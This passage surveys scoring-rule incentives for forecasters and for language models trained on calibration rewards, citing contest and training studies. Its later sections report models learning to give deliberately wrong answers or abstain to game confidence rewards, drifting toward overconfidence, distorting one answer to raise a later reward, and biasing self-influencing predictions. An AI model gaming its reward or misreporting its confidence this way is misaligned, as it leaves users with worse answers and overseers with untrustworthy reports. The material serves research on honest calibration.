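The main example consists of blocks of three days. The weather on the first day is a fair coin toss, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of wet days in her 50% group will typically differ from 50 by about 4. A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If that day is wet, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it is dry, she says 50% on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Every block then adds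 one wet day and one dry day to her 50% group, so her record is perfectly calibrated. Her total Brier penalty over the 100 blocks is 50, compared with 25 for the honest forecaster.

The table gives their findings for the total penalty over T forecasts. Smooth calibration error treats nearby forecasts, such as 70% and 71%, almost as one group. U-calibration is the greatest regret anyone could have from relying on the forecasts instead of one fixed probability throughout.

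| Measure | Honest forecaster, in a bad case | Strategic forecaster, same case | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Order of T | 0 | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | Order of √T | 0 | Yes |
| U-calibration | Order of √T | At most a constant | Yes |
| Brier and other proper scores | Lowest possible | No better | No |

Proper scores fail completeness, the requirement that a forecaster's average penalty approach zero if she reports the true probabilities. A forecaster who honestly gives each fair coin toss a 0.5 chance of heads gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 every time. Her score alone doesn't show whether the penalty comes from the randomness of the coins or from errors in her forecasts.

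Haghtalab and colleagues address this by tossing a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, computing the smooth calibration error on the days that remain, and averaging over all possible tosses. The strategic forecaster's trick depends on pairing a wet day with a dry one, but the tosses often keep only one day of a pair. They prove that lying can then reduce a forecaster's expected penalty by at most a constant factor compared with honest forecasting.

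This measure doesn't limit the regret of people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that no complete measure can do so and remain even approximately truthful in every case. The difficulty is that a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect on people's decisions if it crosses a threshold. Qiao and Zhao also give a measure that does limit regret. If small random disturbances keep the true probabilities from sitting exactly on a threshold, this measure is truthful up to a factor that grows only slowly as the disturbances shrink.

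### Exact truthfulness for a batch

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful when the forecaster gives all her answers before learning any outcomes. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, they divide the forecasts into those below it and those above, add up the differences between report and outcome in each group, and square each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all cutoffs and divided by T².

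Suppose Ana thinks two unrelated claims are 40% and 60% likely. The usual squared calibration error groups forecasts by their stated probability, adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts in each group, squares that total, and divides it by the size of the group. If Ana answers honestly, the claims are in separate groups, and her expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 before dividing by the number of forecasts. If she says 50% for both, they share a group, and her expected penalty falls to 0.48/2 = 0.24, even though she has hidden that she thinks one claim is more likely than the other.

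Without the division by group size, the penalty is 0.48 either way. In general, the expected squared total of a group is the square of its bias plus the sum of the variances of its outcomes. The variances add up to the same amount however Ana groups the claims, so only bias can raise her expected penalty, and honest reports have no bias.

However, as the example shows, saying 50% for both claims does as well as answering honestly. On any fixed list of claims, someone who knows the average probability can give it for every claim without doing worse. Honesty is the only best strategy when she must choose how to answer before the questioner draws the claims at random. The questioner therefore still needs a strictly proper score to reward sharp forecasts.

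The choice of calibration measure affects comparisons between prediction models as well as forecasters' incentives. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu (2025) extends truthful calibration measures to questions with more than two answers. Lu finds that with untruthful measures, the ranking of models can reverse when the number of groups changes.

### Why a sequence is harder

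*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive between forecasts, no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful at once, even if the events are independent.

A measure that ignores the order of the forecasts illustrates the proof. Ana forecasts ten fair coin tosses and then ten certain events. With a probability of 1/1,024, all ten tosses come up tails. If she is honest throughout, her record then has ten forecasts of 50% that all failed. If she instead keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events, half of her 50% forecasts come true. Any sound and complete measure must score the second record better once the sequence is long enough, so a forecaster who lies only after such a run does better on average than an honest one. The full proof covers measures that depend on the order.

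Ana can profit only after a very unlikely run, so she may gain almost nothing on average. Gokul and colleagues use this to build measures that are very nearly truthful. The measures leave out calibration error below a threshold that an honest forecaster's error almost never exceeds, and add a Brier penalty with a small weight. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is then at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible one, where δ shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. Over a long sequence, the remaining incentive to lie is negligible. But the guarantee holds only on average, and a forecaster who has already had a terrible run may still have a good reason to lie.

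### A single prize for the best total

Contests also make questions affect one another, even when the organiser uses a proper score for each one. If only the highest total wins, a contestant wants the best chance of coming first rather than the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think rain is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it rains, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%. Doing so lowers her expected quadratic score by only about 0.02.

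A contestant who earns nothing for second place may accept a lower average score for a more variable one, which is the reverse of hedging. With many questions, she can do this by pushing her answers to related claims in the same direction, so that they all succeed or fail together.

The effect is strongest in large contests. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), when there are enough contestants and each responds to what the others do, all of them report only 0% or 100%. The winner is whoever happens to pick the right combination of outcomes.

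Someone well ahead of the others has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) consider biased coins whose biases only one contestant knows. Suppose there are 32 coins, Ana knows that each lands on its favoured side 70% of the time, and her rivals report 50% for every coin. If she honestly reports 70%, she beats them if more than 60% of the coins land on their favoured sides. If she reports 60%, she needs only more than 55%, which raises her chance of winning from 87% to 97%.

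Monroe and colleagues show that the leader's best report stays some distance from her credence however many events there are. This contradicts forecasters' general assumption that long contests make people honest. In this example, though, lying gains her less and less as the contest gets longer, because she would win almost every long contest anyway. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks she could win and is unsure enough about the other's reports.

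### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the only best choice if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. A contestant can choose from infinitely many probabilities to report, but there are only finitely many possible winners, so some different reports must have the same result. The organiser therefore has to pick the winner by lottery.

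In their method, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where n is the number of contestants and scores lie between 0 and 1. The other contestants' scores don't depend on her report, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports it and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. With several events, the organiser picks one at random and holds the lottery for that event. As with other payments in chances of a prize, attitudes to risk don't matter.

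The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. In a contest with n people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster competing in a group of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for a single event with two contestants and under mild conditions, no other method that encourages honest forecasts and favours the better forecaster gives that forecaster a larger advantage.

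A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Contestants still do best by reporting honestly if they believe the events are independent.

This can take a very long time. Suppose the true chance of rain is always 80%, and one forecaster always reports 80% while the other reports 90%. The better forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of 50.5%, so she needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. In an ordinary contest, where the organiser compares total scores, about 170 events would be enough if both forecasters stayed honest. An organiser who wants to find the best forecaster may reasonably prefer the ordinary contest and accept some distortion in the reports.

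### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Some contestants optimise for the prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions, about 30 competitors and one forecaster who knew the true distributions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly. Distorting one answer could raise this to 16.2%, and distorting two could raise it to 17.3%. These gains are probably a little overstated, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many simulated strategies. After about ten questions,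 the benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller.

They found a larger problem in the scoring on Good Judgment Open and similar sites. A forecaster's Brier score was averaged over the time a question stayed open, and a question could close early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. A report r for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The forecaster minimises

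0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52)r²,

and her best report is 74%. The site could fix this by giving each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about Thailand's prime minister on which the early forecasts looked too high, but one such question is weak evidence that forecasters were responding to the rule.

Even a proper score can discourage people from answering some questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 will expect to worsen that average by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. If she reports anything between 40% and 60%, her average will get worse whatever the outcome.

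Rewarding total points has the opposite effect. In *Mantic Monday* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed a dispute about the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus's scoring rule at the time was proper for each question, but on some questions forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who researched one question for an hour. The founder of Metaculus replied that the site benefits from many predictions, and that people chasing points do best by copying the crowd, which leaves the average unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen think copying still does some harm, because old copied forecasts make the crowd's average slow to respond to news.

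Competition also gives forecasters a reason to keep information to themselves. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing brought no advantage.

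## Training and prompting language models with scores and bets

A developer can apply a scoring rule to a language model during training, or describe a bet in the prompt, the text the model responds to. Only training changes the model, and nobody pays out on the bet.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer each question many times, gives each response a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with higher rewards more likely. If, on some type of question, a stated confidence of 70% receives a higher average reward than one of 90%, training makes 70% more common on those questions. This happens whether or not the model wants anything, and it is all that "incentive" means for a model. Because the goal is to maximize average reward, the calculations for a risk-neutral Ana apply.

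A bet in a prompt has no such mechanism. Its wording can still change the response, presumably because the model has learned from human writing how people behave when they gamble. But no theorem about scoring rules shows that the wording will make the stated confidence more honest, so only experiments can determine whether it does.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and state its confidence. Its best answer is "Canberra", and it is right in 40% of the cases it can't tell apart from this one. Across those cases it earns 0.4 on average whether it states 40% or 100%, so it has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so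 guessing can only help.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model answered 63% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers asked for its confidence, its average Brier score and its expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% sure would get the same figures, because it would receive a full-point penalty on each of the 37% of answers that were wrong. The reward neither required nor discouraged this overconfidence.

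### Adding a Brier term

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the Brier score from the reward. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

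The last term is zero only when q equals p, so reporting an honest confidence is best whatever the answer. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

Scoring only the model's confidence wouldn't achieve this, because the model could answer "Paris" with 0% confidence, as Ana could in the quiz. The table compares the average rewards.

| Reward | "Canberra", stating 40% | "Canberra", stating 100% | "Paris", stating 0% |
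|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier term only | −0.24 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.27 | Unlimited loss | 0 |

The weight on the Brier term is the relative stake, w. "Canberra" with an honest confidence earns more than "Paris" at a stake of 1, but not at a stake of 2. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns more than a deliberately wrong one if w is below 1/(1 − p), so a stake of 1 is low enough for every p above zero. Damani and colleagues prove that for any proper rule with bounded penalties, some finite reward for correctness is enough to make such answers earn more than deliberately wrong ones. The logarithmic rule's penalties are unbounded, so with any fixed reward for correctness, some unlikely answers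 still earn less than a deliberately wrong one.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on HotpotQA and another on 15,000 maths problems, and tested each on familiar and new tasks. For the HotpotQA model, the new tasks were six datasets of trivia, maths, science and common-sense questions. To vary the difficulty of its training questions, they gave two-thirds of the questions without one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer.

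| Training | Accuracy, familiar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
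| Maths: correctness and Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term reduced accuracy on familiar tasks by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. It also roughly halved the error on new tasks, where training for correctness alone had made calibration worse than in the untrained model. But the remaining error of 0.21 means that stated confidence and actual accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average.

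Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyse possible mistakes. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness, its error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

They also had the model answer the same question several times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Only one of the answers can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on new tasks they were often higher, so a bookmaker could have made a Dutch book against the model.

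### When the reward for confidence is too large

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues work out which rewards encourage deliberately wrong answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They show that to avoid encouraging deliberately wrong answers, the pair must be proper, and f(c) must be at least as large as g(c) when c is close to 0.

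The second condition is enough because, when a model states its confidence honestly, its average reward changes at a rate of f(c) − g(c) as its chance of being right rises. Under a proper rule, this difference never shrinks as c rises. If it isn't negative near 0, it isn't negative anywhere, so a better answer never has a lower average reward. With the Brier term at a stake of 1, f and g are both 0 at c = 0, so the reward just meets the condition. At a stake of 2, f(0) is −1, so the reward doesn't meet it.

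Tan and colleagues connect this to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which scores a right answer 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t, so stating a confidence of c amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below c. If the quiz at each threshold t is weighted by 2(1 − t), the scores add up to 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. This is the bundle of small bets from Schervish's theorem, with abstaining in place of refusing to buy.

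Tan and colleagues then trained three small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, with various rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B. For "HotpotQA, text removed", the researchers deleted two source paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems.

| Reward | A deliberately wrong answer earns more if the best answer's chance is | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, text removed, easy | HotpotQA, text removed, hard | HotpotQA |
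|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier term only | Anything below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | Never | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | Below 50% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | Below 65% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and 0.19 times the logarithmic score | Below about 1% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

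This is the same manipulation as in Ana's quiz. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Where, in theory, only some questions could earn a higher reward when answered wrongly, accuracy on HotpotQA with text removed fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions. This is the expected pattern if the model stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right.

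The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. When the Brier term was doubled, the model gave up even on the easy DeepMath problems, although it must have had a better than even chance on some of them. On hard problems from another maths dataset, BigMath, the theory predicts that the model would often give up, but its accuracy was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% it reached when trained for correctness only. One reward that meets all the conditions still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. The conditions describe the best possible behaviour under a reward, and training may not find it.

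Training also doesn't always produce honest confidence, and the choice among proper rules affects whether models end up overconfident or underconfident. Some rules penalise overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most lenient towards underconfidence. The trained models' errors mostly followed this ranking, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence.

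### A betting game and a loss on confidence tokens

In 2025, Stangel and colleagues proposed a reward that they describe as a betting game, in which the model bets on its own answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. The reward is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the model's stated confidence, not a bet at fixed odds. The designers keep the confidence away from 0 and 1 and rescale the reward to between −1 and 1.

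Used alone, it is also one of the rewards that drove accuracy to almost zero in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. Damani and colleagues make the same objection to the betting game, and think larger models are especially likely to exploit it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the game in a system that orders medical tests and proposes a diagnosis, stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They alternate the game with ordinary training on the correct diagnoses, which separately trains the system to give right answers.

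Another way to protect the answer is to leave it out of the reward altogether. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model write its answer and then train only the number that follows. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it might produce. ConfTuner takes the probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that the model gives to the confidence levels from 0% to 100%, and computes

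loss = sum of qᵢ(y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its confidence at random according to those probabilities.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the sum of qᵢ(i/100 − p)². This is linear in the probabilities qᵢ, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the level closest to p. For an answer with a 66.7% chance, that is 67%. The linear rule failed for Ana because linearity pushed her report to 0 or 1, but here it pushes the model to put all its probability on the right number. Because the answer is already written when the loss applies, the loss doesn't directly reward wrong answers.

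The results depended heavily on the model. After training on HotpotQA, the calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, it fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen. Qwen remained very overconfident, which shows that a theorem about the best possible loss doesn't guarantee good calibration after training.

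ConfTuner can calculate its loss for every confidence level at once, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample responses and score them. In *Narrow Decision Models*, an October 2026 paper on small models that sort documents, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues argue for training directly on proper scores whenever the correct labels are known. They believe this leads to the same optimum as a calibration reward, without the random variation that sampling introduces.

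All these methods teach a model to predict how the grader will mark its answer. If the grader compares text exactly and marks a correct answer wrong because of its wording, the model learns to be less confident in such answers. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. The models in these comparisons are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the figures don't show how well the methods work on the largest commercial systems.

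### Wagers with an imaginary currency

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a December 2025 pilot that tested whether a bet in the prompt helps. Six language models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether each answer would be right. The predicting models were given the question and a short description of each answering model, and they saw the results after every 25 questions.

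In the control condition, the predictors only said yes or no. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, winning or losing the amount staked. Each predictor went through each condition three times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition. The predictors could not influence the answers they were betting on.

Accuracy was 81.5% with wagers and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .089). The predictors with wagers did worse in the first round (75.3% vs. 79.4%) and better in the last (87.2% vs. 82.3%). They improved by 12.0 percentage points, significantly more than the other group's 2.9 (p = .011), but part of that gain came from their lower first-round accuracy.

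The improvement with wagers may have had little to do with better judgment of individual questions. Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Always predicting "right" for the strong four and "wrong" for the weak two would have scored 86.2%, more than either condition achieved overall. The predictors with wagers came closer to this rule, predicting success for the weak models about 31% of the time, compared with about 48% in the control condition. Besides the wager, the prompts also differed in how they addressed the model, with one calling it "a careful forecaster" and the other "an expert gambler and forecaster".

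The stakes themselves were more informative.

| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes clearly went with more accurate predictions, and Todasco considers this confidence signal the main finding. Some of the pattern may come from the rules of the game, because the stakes in a round couldn't add up to more than the predictor's balance. This limited the average stake in the first round to 6,667 coins. By the last round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, which allowed stakes more than four times as large. Accuracy had also risen by then, so stakes and accuracy would have increased together even if the predictors had staked the same amount on every question within a round.

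A stake also can't be read as a probability, because an even-odds bet whose size the bettor chooses isn't a proper scoring rule. If the bettor is right with probability p, a stake of s coins gains it s(2p − 1) coins on average. At 60%, each extra coin staked gains 0.2 coins, so a risk-neutral bettor stakes the maximum, just as it would at 95%. With a balance of 1,000,000 coins and 150 bets to place, it would stake the maximum, or almost that, on the ten predictions it was surest of and one coin on each of the others. Its stakes would identify those ten predictions but not show how sure it was of any of them.

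A more cautious bettor varies its stakes with its confidence. If it is placing a single bet and maximises the logarithm of its wealth, it stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of its balance, where p is its credence. That is 20% of its balance at a credence of 60%, and 40% at 70%. But the stake then depends on the bettor's attitude to risk as well as its credence, so the questioner would need to know that attitude to work out the credence. Todasco suggests that future experiments ask for explicit probabilities and score them with the Brier or logarithmic rule.

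### Whether models act on their confidence

Eliciting a model's confidence is more useful if the number is related to what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this connection with experiments from March 2026 on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which was among the strongest models by then.

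They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled using separate questions to match how often such answers were right. Then they asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

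GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

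This correlation doesn't prove that confidence causes the choice, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its average internal activity on questions where it was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and on questions where the margin was small. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

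The swing is large, but its interpretation is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues chose the contrasting questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference they added may directly affect the tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answers. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it counts a lower probability of abstaining as part of that shift.

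In another experiment, they told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. This is like offering a bet at one price, and a model that followed the instruction exactly would reveal its credence as the threshold varied. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but far too readily. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. So a bet that exists only in the prompt may not elicit an honest choice, even when its terms call for one.

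Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only weakly to moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. There are therefore at least two ways to measure a model's credence, and applying a scoring rule to stated confidence directly trains only stated confidence.

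## Whether one calibration question changes a language model's answer to another

Suppose a developer asks a language model how likely a claim is, and then asks what Brier score that answer will get. If the developer trains the model on the scores for both answers, training may favour a first answer that makes the second question easier. If the prompt only describes a bet, the model may imitate a person with money at stake. If both questions come in one conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input for the second and can shift it even without any score or bet, an effect researchers call carry-over.

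Timing helps to distinguish carry-over from learned manipulation of the second score. Carry-over can change only the later answer, whereas a model that has learned to manipulate the second score changes its first answer, before anyone has asked the second question.

### Summed rewards and the motive to hedge

A model trained on the sum of several proper scores has no more reason to hedge than a risk-neutral Ana. This assumes that the developer uses the sum unchanged.

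A pass mark on the total score can reward a model for misreporting its credences. Suppose a model gives two unrelated claims a 60% chance each, and earns a reward of 1 if its total Brier penalty is at most 0.5. If it answers honestly, the penalty is 0.16 for each true claim and 0.36 for each false one, so it passes only if both claims are true, which has a 36% chance. If it says 50% for one claim and 60% for the other, it has a 60% chance of passing. If it says 50% for both, it always passes.

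A cap on the total score can produce a genuine hedge. Suppose the developer caps the sum of the two quadratic scores at 1.5 in the earlier example, where the honest answers are 70% for rain and 50% for the river path flooding. An answer of 70% for rain earns 0.91 on a wet day and 0.51 on a dry one. On a wet day, any answer about the path between 36% and 64% then brings the total up to the cap, whether or not the path floods. Within that range, the choice of answer matters only on a dry day, when a lower answer earns more, so the best answer about the path is 36%. The cap works like risk aversion because it makes extra reward worthless once the total is high. Capping each score separately could distort an answer, but it wouldn't link the two questions.

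Many training algorithms also clip the updates so that a single batch of responses can't change the model too much. This mainly limits how fast the model learns and creates no obvious incentive to hedge.

Normalisation is more troublesome. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by their standard deviation. The division is fairly harmless when an answer can only be right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes it as an adaptive step size, and *ReAPO* (2026) finds that, for very large groups, it rescales the update for each prompt without changing its direction. But scores for probabilities take many values, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that normalisation in general changes the exact direction of the update.

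*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that this division pushes models towards overconfidence when they predict uncertain outcomes, and that without it the updates are roughly unbiased. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which one scored higher. This can favour overconfident answers. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model's two responses are 70% and 90%. The 90% response scores higher whenever the event happens, so training favours it seven times out of ten, although its average score is lower. Contestants can gain by exaggerating for the same reason when only the best score wins.

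If the developer normalises the total for several questions, each group becomes a contest for the best total, and the questions can affect one another as they do in a forecasting competition. The size of this effect is unknown. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* reports that normalisation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in experiments with a different reward, a bonus for varied answers.

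### Manipulation within one training episode

An episode is a stretch of text that the developer scores as a whole. Suppose a model's credence in a claim is 80%, and in one episode it must state its probability for the claim and then predict the Brier score that probability will get. If it faces the same two penalties as Ana, its best first answer is 68%, as hers was.

Training will move the model towards 68% only if it credits the first answer with the second reward. Standard GRPO does this because it gives every token in a response the same credit, and so do methods that credit each step with all the rewards that follow it. A developer can prevent this by crediting the first answer with only its own Brier score, or by ending the episode after the first answer and starting another in which that answer is fixed text. With either change, the best first answer is 80%, and the best prediction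 of its score is 0.16.

Rewarding each answer separately removes the incentive for manipulation, but the same parameters still produce both answers, so training on the second question could change how the model answers the first. That change need not follow the formula for manipulation, and could even move the answer in the opposite direction.

Tan and colleagues' models learned to give deliberately wrong answers, which shows that training can teach a model to exploit a link of this kind. But those answers were to quiz and maths questions, and the gain from getting them wrong was large. Moving a probability from 80% to 68% raises the total reward by only about 0.02, which may be too small for noisy training to pick up.

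### Predictions that influence their own outcome

Even a single prediction can go wrong if it affects the event it is about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money.

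Suppose a newspaper prints a forecaster's probability of a bank run, and the chance of a run is 64% plus a fifth of the printed probability. If the forecaster predicts 80%, the chance becomes 64% + 16% = 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a prediction a fixed point, and use it as their standard of honesty because it matches what the forecaster believes once the prediction is out. But a forecaster who maximises the quadratic score will predict 90%. The chance of a run is then 82%, so the prediction is 8 percentage points too high. The expected Brier score (lower is better) still falls from 0.160 to 0.154, because the event is closer to certain and so easier to predict.

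In general, if a prediction p leads to a chance f(p), the forecaster minimises

f(p)[1 − f(p)] + [p − f(p)]².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can reduce it by changing the event. The second measures inaccuracy and is zero at a fixed point. Under the quadratic rule, the error for a yes-or-no event is at most the strength of the influence times the prediction's distance from 50%. In the bank example, that limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated random influences on events with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring predictions were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

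For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable proper rule can make the error as small as the questioner likes if the influence has a known limit. However, such a rule must weight accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

When a model is asked about rain and then about its own Brier score, its first answer doesn't change the chance of rain, but it does affect the reward for the second answer. The second reward therefore distorts the first answer unless the developer stops counting it toward that answer. Removing other questions wouldn't help with the newspaper's prediction of a bank run, because the prediction affects the run directly.

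The training remedies resemble each other. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that hold the chance of the event fixed while adjusting the prediction, then let the chance respond, and repeat. In the bank example, a starting prediction of 50% makes the chance 74%, so the next prediction is 74%. The one after that is 78.8%, and the sequence approaches 80%. The method never rewards a prediction for changing the event. Rewarding two questions in separate episodes is similar, because the first answer is taken as given when the second is scored.

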